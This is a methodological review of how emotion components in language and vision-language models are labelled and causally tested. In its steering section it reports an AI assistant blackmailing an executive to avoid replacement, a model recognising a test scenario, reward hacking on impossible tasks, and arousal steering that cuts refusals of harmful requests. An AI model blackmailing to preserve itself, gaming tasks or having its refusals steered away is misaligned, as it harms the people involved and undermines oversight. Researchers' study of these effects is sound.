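### One component under three lists

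Suppose a component has high values for clips of roller coasters, cliff jumps and near misses in traffic. The table shows how the rule that Du and colleagues used would label it from each of three lists: Ekman's six basic emotions, Cowen and Keltner's 34 categories, and valence and arousal alone.

| List | Strongest correlations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Six basic emotions | fear 0.40, surprise 0.18 | fear |
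| 34 categories | anxiety 0.48, excitement 0.45, fear 0.40 | anxiety, excitement, fear |
| Valence and arousal | arousal 0.42, valence −0.06 | arousal-high |

A wide gap between the top emotion and the next is evidence for a label only if the list includes the plausible alternatives. "Fear" looks like the most precise of the three labels because it is a single emotion and the next emotion's correlation is 0.22 lower. But "fear" also has the weakest top correlation of the three, and the gap is that wide only because the list omits anxiety and excitement.

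The valence correlation is near zero because the thrilling clips are pleasant and the near misses are not, so the two cancel out. Someone with only valence ratings might conclude that the component has nothing to do with emotion.

Llama's component 4 is a real example of this. It correlates with excitement at 0.490, anxiety at 0.454 and fear at 0.399. If the list had only the six basic emotions, with joy standing in for happiness, the component's top term would be fear. Readers would then expect its clips to be unpleasant, even though its strongest correlation is with excitement, which is usually pleasant.

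### Missing, split and overlapping terms

When the list lacks the emotion that best fits a component, the method labels the component with a related emotion, often one with a fairly high correlation. Suppose a component correlates with excitement at 0.8, excitement correlates with happiness at 0.5, and the list includes happiness but not excitement. If the component is related to happiness only through excitement, it will correlate with happiness at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. That is four times the threshold of 0.1 that Du and colleagues set for an interpretable component, so passing the threshold doesn't show that the list includes the best term.

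Short lists cover some kinds of emotion especially badly. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), which tests how well models recognise emotions in short scenes, rejected Ekman's six emotions because only one of them is positive. With that list, separate components for craving, triumph and romance could all be labelled "happiness".

Leaving a rating scale out of the list can distort the labels more than leaving out an emotion word. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that some pairs of emotions are impossible to tell apart without a particular dimension. For example, fear concerns a present and identified threat, while anxiety concerns a vague future one. If a list has no scale for this difference, a component that responds only to fear and one that responds only to anxiety can get the same label, however precise the ratings are.

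Adding terms solves this problem but can split a good label into several weaker ones. Suppose a component correlates at 0.6 with ratings of "fear or horror", and a longer list replaces this term with separate ratings of fear and horror, which are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If the component matches both equally well, its correlation with each is 0.6 / √2 = 0.42. Its best match now explains 18% of its variance instead of 36%, although the component hasn't changed. Best-match correlations from coarse and fine lists are therefore not directly comparable.

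GoEmotions is a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, and the list of emotions includes groups of near-synonyms. As *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) points out, the original analysis of GoEmotions found that the human labels themselves cluster into broader groups. A split label or an overlap between neighbouring labels is therefore not enough to show that the model confuses emotions that people keep apart. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* reduced the 27 emotions to ten, partly by dropping emotions that arise from similar evaluations of a situation. For instance, it dropped love, caring and admiration because they resemble gratitude in being positive and directed at another person.

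Terms can also overlap because they describe the same clips in different ways. Qwen2-VL's component 24, for instance, matches fear, low safety and low control almost equally well, because frightening clips usually show people who are unsafe and not in control. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that a switch from one emotion label to another may reflect a nearby boundary rather than a large change in feeling. Similarly, a slightly different group of raters could put "safety-low" first without any real change in what the component tracks.

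If component 24 were linked to safety only through fear, its correlation with safety would be its correlation with fear (0.360) times the correlation between the fear and safety ratings. If the two ratings had a correlation of −0.7, for example, the result would be −0.25, weaker than the actual −0.357. In that case, the component would have to track something that each rating captures only partly, such as danger.

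A longer list also raises the best match slightly by chance alone. For a component unrelated to every term, the typical best match over 2,180 independent clips is 0.03 with six terms, 0.05 with 48, and 0.08 with the 5,929 object properties that Zheng and colleagues used. This matters mainly for weak labels. This effect could explain a rise from 0.09 to 0.12 after switching to a longer list, but not a rise from 0.40 to 0.48.

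### Recounting the "hybrid code"

Du and colleagues say their most profound discovery is that both models "converged on a hybrid coding scheme" that blends emotion categories with affective dimensions. As evidence, they count 15 Llama components and 13 Qwen2-VL components whose labels contain both kinds of term. For example, a Llama component that responds to car crashes correlates positively with horror and negatively with a dimension called upswing. The researchers see this as support for Cowen and Keltner's view that emotions are both categorical and graded, and as a way to reconcile the categorical and dimensional sides of the old debate.

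The study's published list contains 15 mixed labels for Llama and 13 for Qwen2-VL. But these totals include three components whose best correlation is below the study's threshold of 0.1, namely Llama's components 22 and 24 and Qwen2-VL's component 8. The figure that accompanies the claim covers only interpretable components, so the totals should be 13 for Llama and 12 for Qwen2-VL.

A bigger problem is that most of the mixed labels rest on weak correlations. The median top correlation is 0.134 for Llama's mixed components and 0.379 for its others. For Qwen2-VL, the medians are 0.271 and 0.484. Nine of Llama's 15 mixed components have a top correlation below 0.14.

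The fixed gap of 0.1 explains much of this pattern. Suppose a component correlates with horror at 0.60, safety at −0.45 and control at −0.40. Horror leads by 0.15, so the label is "horror". If noise in the component halves every correlation, they become 0.30, −0.225 and −0.20. The gaps are now 0.075 and 0.025, so the noise alone has changed the label to the "hybrid" "horror, safety-low, control-low".

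Long labels are likely to mix categories and dimensions even if their terms are picked at random. Of the 17,296 ways to pick three terms from the list of 48, 63% include at least one category and one dimension. For two terms, the share is 42%, and a label with only one term cannot be mixed. Applying these percentages to the lengths of the published labels gives the number of mixed labels to expect from random terms.

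| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with three terms | 23 | 15 |
| Labels with two terms | 1 | 8 |
| Labels with one term | 6 | 7 |
| Mixed labels expected from random terms | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| Mixed labels published | 15 | 13 |

The expected and published numbers are nearly identical. The terms are not random, since the stronger labels fit their clips well. But the lengths of the labels and the make-up of the list would produce about as many mixed labels without a hybrid code, so their number is not evidence for one.

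The human system built from dimension ratings supports the same conclusion. It received no category ratings, yet six of its 30 labels are mixed, including "anxiety, safety-low, fear". Category terms appear because clips with a certain profile of safety, control and valence also tend to evoke certain emotions. A component can therefore get a mixed label even if it was built from only one of the two kinds of rating.

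### What survives of the claim

Some of the mixed components do match both categories and dimensions. The next table shows how many labels have at least one of each with a correlation above a given threshold.

| Minimum for both kinds of term | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 15 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 |

The strongest case in Qwen2-VL is component 28, which correlates with anger at 0.460, fairness at −0.456 and horror at 0.447. This combination makes sense because people often get angry about things they consider unfair. Llama's component 1 has higher correlations, with valence at 0.612, upswing at 0.580 and amusement at 0.544.

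The counts in the table are minimums, because the gap of 0.1 also excludes dimensions that correlate well with strong components. Qwen2-VL's component 9 correlates with craving at 0.794, so the rule would drop valence from its label even if valence correlated with it at 0.65. The rule overstates mixing in weak components and may understate it in strong ones. Applying the same minimum correlation to all 48 dimensions for every component would avoid both errors.

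Du and colleagues also present evidence that does not depend on the labels. When they mapped the clips using each model's components, clips of the same emotion formed clusters, with gradual transitions between them. For example, the map moved from clips of romance to clips of sexual desire as arousal increased. This fits the idea of categories joined by gradients, although a two-dimensional map of 30 components inevitably distorts some distances.

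Their claim that the models organise emotion mainly by category is better supported, at least for Qwen2-VL. The top term is a category for 28 of its 30 components, while choosing terms at random from the list would give about 21. For Llama the number is 23, close to chance. Among components with a top correlation above 0.3, the top term is a category for 15 of 16 in Qwen2-VL and 10 of 12 in Llama. The high share of categories may partly come from the shape of the data, since sparse components resemble category ratings more than they do two-sided scales.

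A component that correlates strongly with both an emotion category and a dimension may not have a hybrid code. Nearly every emotion has a typical valence, so a component that tracks only anger will also correlate with unpleasantness. Researchers can use the existing ratings to test whether the dimension helps to predict the component once the category is known. For component 28, anger alone explains 21% of the variance. If the anger and unfairness ratings correlate at 0.5, adding unfairness raises this to 28%, and the component carries information about fairness that the label "anger" misses. If they correlate at 0.9, adding unfairness raises it only to 22%, and the two terms are almost interchangeable.

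### Changing the ratings or the emotions

The list of emotions can affect the results because it determines which ratings researchers compare with the components and, in some studies, which stimuli they use to compute the components. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) tested both effects on six versions of Google's language model Gemma 2, using the procedure Sofroniew and colleagues developed for Claude.

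Hollowell first kept the components fixed and changed only the human ratings. The five sets of ratings were the original ratings of 45 emotion words, two larger sets covering 161 and 126 of the 171 emotions, and a version of each larger set cut down as far as possible to the original 45 words. The study's main conclusions about valence and arousal were the same with all five. With the original ratings, the correlation between the first principal component and valence was between 0.71 and 0.78 in every model.

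Changing the emotions used to compute the components had a larger effect. With all 171 emotions, arousal matched the second component. When Hollowell computed the components from only the 45 rated emotions, arousal instead matched the third component in all six models, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.77. Arousal matched the second component in five models with the set of 161 emotions, but in only two with the set of 126.

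Arousal is still present in all of these models. The second and third components have nearly equal variances when computed from the 45 emotions, so their order is unstable. When Hollowell drew random samples of the 45 words, arousal corresponded to the second component only 25% to 36% of the time, depending on the model. Reporting that a model has an arousal axis is therefore safer than reporting that its second component is arousal.

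The way researchers turn feelings into a score can matter as much as the list of emotions. In *Robust to Which Measure?* (Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026), Ryan Kim used 351,734 stories that people had written about their relationships to test whether more complex stories are also more emotional. Kim's first measure of emotion was the absolute value of a story's net valence, which is the sum of its positive and negative sentences. It correlated with complexity at −0.061.

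Net valence makes some very emotional stories look neutral. If four sentences have valences of +3, −3, +1 and −1, the net valence is 0, the same as for a story with no emotion. The average size of the four values is 2, and their root mean square (the square root of the average squared value) is 2.24. When Kim used these two measures instead, the correlations with complexity were 0.186 and 0.220. In an earlier study of 351,734 relationship stories, also described by Research Communities by Springer Nature, Kim scored emotional intensity directly from 0 to 10 and found a correlation of 0.009.

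All of these correlations are small, the largest explaining less than 5% of the variance, and none involves a component of a neural network. But the same cancellation could mislead someone labelling components. A component that tracks emotional intensity, whether pleasant or unpleasant, might show no correlation with valence but a clear one with the distance of valence from its midpoint. Researchers who use valence ratings can calculate that distance from them and add it to their list.

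### Rating situations on 17 appraisal scales

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) found that a list of scales does not necessarily make emotions look continuous, although one might expect it to if lists strongly shape findings. Eight language models and 72 people in the United States rated 270 everyday situations, each chosen to evoke one of 15 emotions. They were told to imagine the situation and the emotion they had felt, then to rate the situation from 1 to 11 on 17 appraisal scales, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took.

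The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the emotion from the 17 ratings. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the 15 emotions, was 0.63 to 0.80 on the models' ratings and 0.26 on people's. The models gave similar ratings to situations that evoke the same emotion, and their ratings differed more between emotions than people's did. People's ratings of situations that evoke guilt, for example, varied more from one situation to another and overlapped more with their ratings for other emotions.

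Part of the difference could come from noise, because each situation had fewer than four human raters on average, and their agreement was modest. The study reports that the results hold after controlling for this. Naming the emotion could also have led the models to give its typical profile. When the researchers left the name out, the models separated the emotions less, but still more than people did, even though people had seen the names.

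This supports the view that language models organise emotions by category, and the evidence does not depend on a labelling rule or on a list with more categories than scales. But the evidence comes from answers to questionnaires, so it does not show that any single component corresponds to guilt. The models may also separate emotions into categories more sharply than the people whose ratings supply the labels. If so, a component could closely match how the model represents guilt and still correlate only moderately with human ratings of guilt.

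### Letting people choose the words

Instead of choosing from a closed list, people can look at what a component responds to and name it themselves. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used this method for 70 components of VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. They derived the components from odd-one-out choices, as in the emotion study. For each one, 12 people saw a grid of 30 images in five rows and wrote up to five labels. The top row showed the images with the highest values, and the rows below came from the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd percentiles. The six most frequent labels became the component's description.

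For comparison, the researchers derived 68 components from people's odd-one-out choices. They gave each component the name of the most similar one from a 2020 study by Hebart and colleagues, in which people had named the components.

Open naming allows words that a fixed list leaves out. People described VGG-16's components by shape, colour and material as well as by kind of object. If people named Qwen2-VL's components this way, they might well call component 9 "food" or the adoration components "cute animals", which would reveal a confound that the 48 emotion terms cannot express. People can also decline to name a component. In a separate task, two experts judged whether each component was mainly visual, mainly about meaning, or a mixture. They found six of VGG-16's 70 components and five of the 68 human ones unclear, whereas the closed-list rule would have named all of these.

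Top examples favour labels that are too general. The lower rows of the grid help by letting people see whether a theme continues as the values fall. But the grid stops at the 32nd percentile, so it does not show images on which the component is inactive, and a label that is too general can still look right.

Giving two components the same name also makes them look more alike than they are. Mahner and colleagues paired each human component with the VGG-16 component that correlated with it most strongly, and the correlations in the best pairs were about 0.80. In one pair that seemed to represent animals, the human component was consistently high for animals, but the VGG-16 component was low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and natural objects. In another pair, the human component tracked string-like things, while the VGG-16 component also responded to other objects, perhaps because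 they were thin and curved.

The main drawback of open naming is that it produces words instead of numbers, so researchers have no ratings to correlate with the component. Without them, they cannot calculate a noise ceiling, test the label against chance or compare it with the second-best label. Names also depend on who gives them. All 12 participants belonged to a laboratory, and a different group might have used other words for the same images.

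Language models can name components too, as GPT-4 did for about 300,000 neurons in the study by Bills and colleagues. They make it practical to name every component and can suggest terms that a small group of people would miss. But agreement between several language models is weaker evidence than it seems. *Too Categorical to be Human* found that models from different companies agreed more closely in their appraisals of each emotion than random groups of people did. If three models all call a component "guilt", they may share a stereotype of guilt.

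The best use of open naming is to extend the list. Suppose people looking at one of the adoration components write "cute", "baby animals" and "adorable". The researchers could then ask new participants to rate all the clips for cuteness and correlate these ratings with the component. If the correlation on clips not used for the naming is 0.75 for cuteness and only 0.63 for adoration, "cuteness" is the better label. This method allows labels from outside the original list and still measures how well they fit, but it requires one new set of ratings.

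### Relabelling as a test

Since the choice of list can change a name, researchers can test a label by changing the list on purpose:

1. Keep the components fixed and choose several lists before looking at any correlations. They should include a short list of basic emotions, a long one, a set of scales and some words for the content of the clips.
2. Use half of the clips to choose a label from each list, and measure its correlation on the other half, so that longer lists gain no advantage from chance.
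3. Use each label to predict the component's correlations with the terms on the other lists. If a component tracks fear at 0.6, and fear correlates with safety at −0.7, it should correlate with safety at about −0.42.
4. Report any label for which these predictions fail, together with the clips responsible.

Much of this could be done without new ratings of the clips that Du and colleagues used. The 34 categories already include close equivalents of the six basic emotions, and the 14 dimensions include valence and arousal. Han and colleagues collected ratings on 28 other scales for about 1,000 of the clips, and Cowen and colleagues collected new ratings in English and Japanese. These later ratings are especially useful because they come from different raters, whose errors are independent of those in the original ratings.

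Different labels from different lists can still support one another. "Craving", "happiness" and "valence-high" could all describe one component at different levels of detail. If one list gives "fear" and another gives "excitement", the labels are harder to reconcile, and the component probably tracks something the two emotions have in common, such as danger or speed.

When two labels for a component seem to conflict, researchers can choose between them by comparing its values on clips that fit only one of them. Qwen2-VL's component 3 correlates most strongly with "surprise" among the categories (0.265) and with control among the dimensions (−0.306), so it could be labelled "surprise" or "low control". A clip of someone slipping on ice would fit both labels, so a better test would compare the component's values on a clip of a surprise party, which fits only "surprise", and one of a person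 slowly sinking in mud, which fits only "low control".

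## Whether the component does what its label says

Labelling a component "fear" can imply three different claims:

- Co-variation: the component rises and falls with people's fear ratings over the test clips.
- Information: the component's value helps to predict how frightening a new stimulus is, even if its content is unlike that of the test clips.
- Use: the model's later processing depends on the component in ways that make sense for fear.

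A correlation with ratings shows only that the component and the ratings vary together. If the correlation comes from a confound, such as darkness in most of the frightening clips, the component will carry no information about fear in clips set in daylight.

A component can also vary with fear and carry information about it without the model using that information. Suppose a model computes a danger value for each clip and uses it to set the strength of a warning. The model also stores a copy of the value that no later step reads.

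| Clip | Danger value | Unused copy | Warning (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm lake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barking dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Fall from a cliff | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The danger value and its copy have the same correlation with fear ratings, so both would be labelled "fear". But setting the copy to 0 for the cliff clip leaves the warning at 10, while setting the danger value to 0 removes the warning. Correlations cannot show this difference, so researchers have to change each component and see how the output changes.

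### Heatmaps and edited videos

Du and colleagues could not change their components inside Qwen2-VL or Llama, because the components summarise the models' answers. Instead, they used two tests that link the components to what the clips show.

The first test produced heatmaps of the image regions that affect a component's value. It used a linear model trained to predict the 30 component values from the features of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. A method called Grad-CAM then estimated which regions of a frame raised the predicted value most. The heatmap for Qwen2-VL's fear component highlighted a hand with an arrow through it, and the one for Llama's low-valence component highlighted an exploding vehicle.

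Llama's heatmaps were often nearly identical to Qwen2-VL's, although Llama had received only captions. Du and colleagues suggest that Llama learned from language which objects cause which emotions. But both sets of heatmaps come from CLIP. The linear model will give similar weights to any two components with similar values over the clips, so their heatmaps will look alike whatever happens inside the two language models. The method also produced similar heatmaps for the systems built from human ratings, which contain no network that processes images.

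A heatmap therefore shows which parts of a frame help CLIP predict a component, not which parts Qwen2-VL relied on. It can still reveal a possible confound, for example if the heatmaps for "craving" always highlight food.

The second test edited videos by changing one component's value:

1. The researchers changed one of a clip's 30 values.
2. A separately trained network, the "emotion projector", converted the 30 values into CLIP's representation of images and text.
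3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, used this representation to redraw the clip.

Lowering the "sexual desire" component from 0.513 to 0.2 turned a runway model's underwear into a formal dress. Raising a component labelled "fear, safety-low" turned a peaceful campfire into a scene with a vehicle leaping through flames.

Du and colleagues conclude that the components "actively encode and influence" the visual features that evoke emotion, but they demonstrated an influence only on Stable Diffusion's output. The emotion projector had learned which content tends to accompany high values of each component, so the edits show what that content looks like. Replacing underwear with a dress is as consistent with a component that tracks bare skin as with one that tracks sexual desire.

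To check the edits, the researchers showed the original and edited clips to Qwen2-VL, the model whose choices had been used to derive the components. They gave it the component's label and asked whether it perceived that emotion and how intense it was. In one of the study's two worked examples, lowering a fear component from 0.857 to 0.2 removed an explosion from the clip, and Qwen2-VL no longer reported fear. In the other, raising an anger component from 0.003 to 0.8 produced a clash between police and protesters, and Qwen2-VL rated the anger at 9 out of 10.

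These answers show that the edits changed the clips' apparent emotion in the expected direction. But they are weak evidence for the labels, because almost any viewer would see anger in a riot, and the question had already mentioned anger. A stricter check would be to rerun the odd-one-out task with the edited clips and estimate their component values from the new choices. The edited component should move to its target while the other 29 stay roughly the same. People who did not know the label could also rate the edited clips.

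### Steering Claude

Steering changes a model's internal state while it processes a text. At each chosen position, researchers replace the state h with

h + s × n × v

where v is a direction of length 1, n is the average length of the model's internal states at that layer, and s is the strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a change 5% as long as a typical state.

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion directions they had built from stories. They first tested whether the directions carried information beyond emotional vocabulary. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, raised activation along the "terrified" direction in later layers.

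They then tested whether the directions affect Claude's stated preferences. Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half as a control. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would win about 77% of them after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering.

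Across 35 emotion directions, those whose activation correlated more strongly with Claude's preferences before steering tended to have larger steering effects (r = 0.85). Correlation was therefore a good guide to how much a direction influenced preferences in this experiment. But the correlations were with Claude's own preferences, so the result does not show that correlations with human ratings would predict a direction's influence equally well.

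Steering also changed how often Claude misbehaved. In one test, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The table shows how often it blackmailed the executive at a steering strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
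| Towards "calm" | 0% |

These figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. In a separate test with impossible programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to 70% as the strength of the "desperate" direction increased from −0.1 to +0.1. Some of the resulting transcripts contained no signs of desperation, so the direction can affect behaviour without making the text sound emotional.

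Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so pleasantness alone does not explain the results. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, then the rate fell. At high strengths, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which the researchers did not count as blackmail. A dose-response curve can therefore change direction because of how researchers score the outcome, even if the emotion's influence keeps growing.

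These experiments are good evidence that Claude uses the directions, although the main text reports no comparison with random directions of the same length. The experiments are less direct evidence for labels based on correlation, because the researchers built each direction from stories about a named emotion instead of finding a component and then naming it.

Finding a similar arrangement of emotions in another model does not show that the model uses it. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the links to behaviour in the Claude study only as "potentially causal". *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) lists steering and ablation (removing a direction) among the experiments still to be done.

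### Valence, arousal and word associations

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered along a valence axis and an arousal axis instead of directions for named emotions. To find these axes, they built directions for 27 emotions from labelled Reddit comments, then combined the principal components of those directions to match the valence and arousal ratings that Llama 3.1-8B gave the 27 emotion words.

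Steering the model along the axes changed the emotional tone of its answers to 130 prompts written without emotional language. The largest changes from valence steering were +0.75 and −0.73 on an automatically scored five-point scale. Arousal steering raised the arousal score by up to 0.50 but lowered it by only 0.16.

The arousal axis also affected refusals. The next table gives results for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The last column shows the probability that the response begins with a word typical of refusals, such as the "I" in "I can't".

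| Arousal steering strength | Refusal rate | Probability of a refusal word first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| −0.10 | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| 0 | 86.5% | 89.6% |
| +0.10 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 65.4% |

Steering in nine random directions left the refusal rate within 2–3 percentage points of its original level, so an arbitrary disturbance of the same size is unlikely to have the same effect as arousal steering. At a strength of +0.45, arousal steering lowered the refusal rate to about 5%, but that figure is less reliable because 29–71% of the responses were abnormal, compared with under 2% at strengths below 0.20.

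Steering along the same axis also changed how often the model agreed with a user's stated opinion (sycophancy). On one set of political questions, it agreed 78% of the time without steering, 61% at a steering strength of −0.30 and 84% at +0.30.

The arousal axis affected behaviour more consistently than the valence axis, but its best correlation with human ratings over 44,728 words was only 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence. Sun and colleagues point out that the correlation is lower partly because arousal is hard to judge from isolated words. Still, a component's correlation with ratings does not reliably indicate how strongly it influences behaviour.

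Sun and colleagues attribute the effect on refusals to "lexical mediation". Words typical of refusals lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal end of the two axes, while words that begin helpful answers, such as "Here" and "Yes", lie towards the other end. Raising arousal therefore makes the model more likely to write "Here", after which it is less likely to refuse.

Sun and colleagues tested this by recording the scores that determine the probabilities of 21 such words at the start of each response, then reusing those scores at every later step. Without steering, this reduced the refusal rate from 86.5% to 26%, while doing the same to 21 random words had no effect. With arousal steering at −0.10, it reduced the refusal rate from 90% to 44%. They conclude that both refusal and the steering effect depend on these words.

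The evidence is stronger for refusal than for the steering effect. With the scores fixed, steering still raised refusal by 18 points, from 26% to 44%, compared with 3.5 points when the scores were free to change. The remaining effect could come from the words, because steering had probably already altered the scores recorded at the start. But the test cannot distinguish this from other routes, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that the words are the only mechanism.

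The axis tracks arousal to some extent and affects refusal. If lexical mediation is correct, this effect could come entirely from the emotional associations of words like "can't" and "Here", without the model becoming bolder when it is more aroused. A label can therefore fit both what a component correlates with and how it changes the tone of a text, yet suggest the wrong reason for its effect on a decision.

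Results for single emotions show a similar problem. At a strength of 0.30, adding the direction for any of six emotions raised refusal on HarmBench from 86.5% to between 92.5% and 98.5%. Joy raised it to 95.5% and sadness to 98.5%, so the increase does not support either label. Excitement also raised refusal, although raising arousal along the arousal axis lowers it. This is possibly because each emotion direction is the difference between emotional and neutral comments, so all six contain whatever distinguishes emotional comments in general. The researchers removed this shared part before computing the arousal axis.

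### The dispute over functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "functional emotions" in Claude. By this they mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They say this does not imply that Claude has any subjective experience.

The researchers also found that the directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, whether it belongs to Claude, the user or a fictional character. They found no lasting emotional state belonging to Claude. High activation along the "desperate" direction therefore shows that desperation is relevant at that point, not that Claude is desperate.

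In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. In their view, the two core functions of emotions are to interpret a situation in light of its context and to reorganise how a person processes information in response. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for some time. They accept that Claude's directions partly serve the first function but see no such reorganisation, arguing that the network's structure is fixed on every pass and that the directions influence its output just as any other feature of the context would.

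They also question whether a consistent internal direction is evidence of an emotion. Like Barrett, they hold that human emotions have no uniform signature in the brain, citing Lindquist and colleagues' meta-analysis of hundreds of imaging studies. So to them, a uniform "fear" direction looks more like a representation of the word's meaning than of fear itself.

Some of this uniformity comes from the method. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged Claude's internal states over about 1,200 stories for each emotion, which gives one direction per emotion however much the stories differ. Comparing directions from different kinds of frightening story would show how much Claude's representation of fear varies.

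The objection about reorganisation can be partly tested. A language model's weights are fixed while it answers, but its attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier word influences the next step, depends on its internal state. Steering towards fear could therefore change what the model attends to. Sofroniew and colleagues mainly measured preferences and behaviour, so their results neither show nor rule out such a change. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept evidence of sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the type of response, and do not require a biological body.

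"Fear" can be a good label for a component that represents the concept of fear and influences the output accordingly, whether or not the model has emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* concludes that the strongest current evidence is for emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

### What a convincing test would include

The best example so far comes from Xing and colleagues, who added an emotion direction to their models' internal states at every image position while the models processed photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, this raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 on average, making it about 140 times as likely. It lowered the log-probability of the other five emotions by 1.43, making them about a quarter as likely. Subtracting the direction instead made the matching emotion less likely and the others more likely.

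A convincing test of a label needs at least three things:

- Dose-response: the effect should grow with the steering strength, at least until the output breaks down. Researchers should test several strengths in both directions and report how much of the output remains coherent.
- Specificity: a "fear" component should affect fear more than neighbouring emotions such as anxiety and horror. An average over all the other emotions can hide an increase in one close neighbour, so each needs its own result.
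- Random directions: directions of the same length but no particular meaning should have much smaller effects. If the real direction has a larger effect than all nine random ones, the smallest possible p-value based on ranks alone is 1/10, so at least 19 random directions are needed to reach 0.05.

Random directions are a weak control by themselves. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 0.016, so steering along a random direction barely changes anything the model uses. Directions for unrelated but meaningful properties are a stronger control.

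Xing and colleagues found that steering along random directions, or along directions perpendicular to the emotions, had effects close to zero. Steering along the emotion directions changed the predicted emotion for 47% of images and the predicted gender for only 2%.

Steering shows that a direction can influence a model, but not that the model normally relies on it. Removing the direction tests this. When Xing and colleagues removed the part of the internal state spanned by the six emotion directions, emotion recognition worsened much more than when they removed a random part with the same number of dimensions.

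A label should also predict how steering changes the model's answers to questions that do not mention the emotion. In the same study, steering towards anger or fear made the model more likely to classify a face as dangerous, and steering towards happiness made it more likely to classify the face as safe. This is stronger evidence for the label than a change in the word the model uses to name the expression.

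Researchers could adapt this method to a component such as Qwen2-VL's "craving":

1. Use half of the clips to find a direction inside Qwen2-VL that predicts the component's values, and check the prediction on the other half.
2. Steer along this direction at several strengths while the model describes new clips and makes odd-one-out choices.
3. Repeat the test with directions for romance and sexual desire, a direction for food, and at least 19 random directions.
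4. Remove the "craving" direction and see whether the model gets worse at recognising craving but not at recognising food.

If steering made the model mention food without any sign of wanting it, "food" would be the better label.
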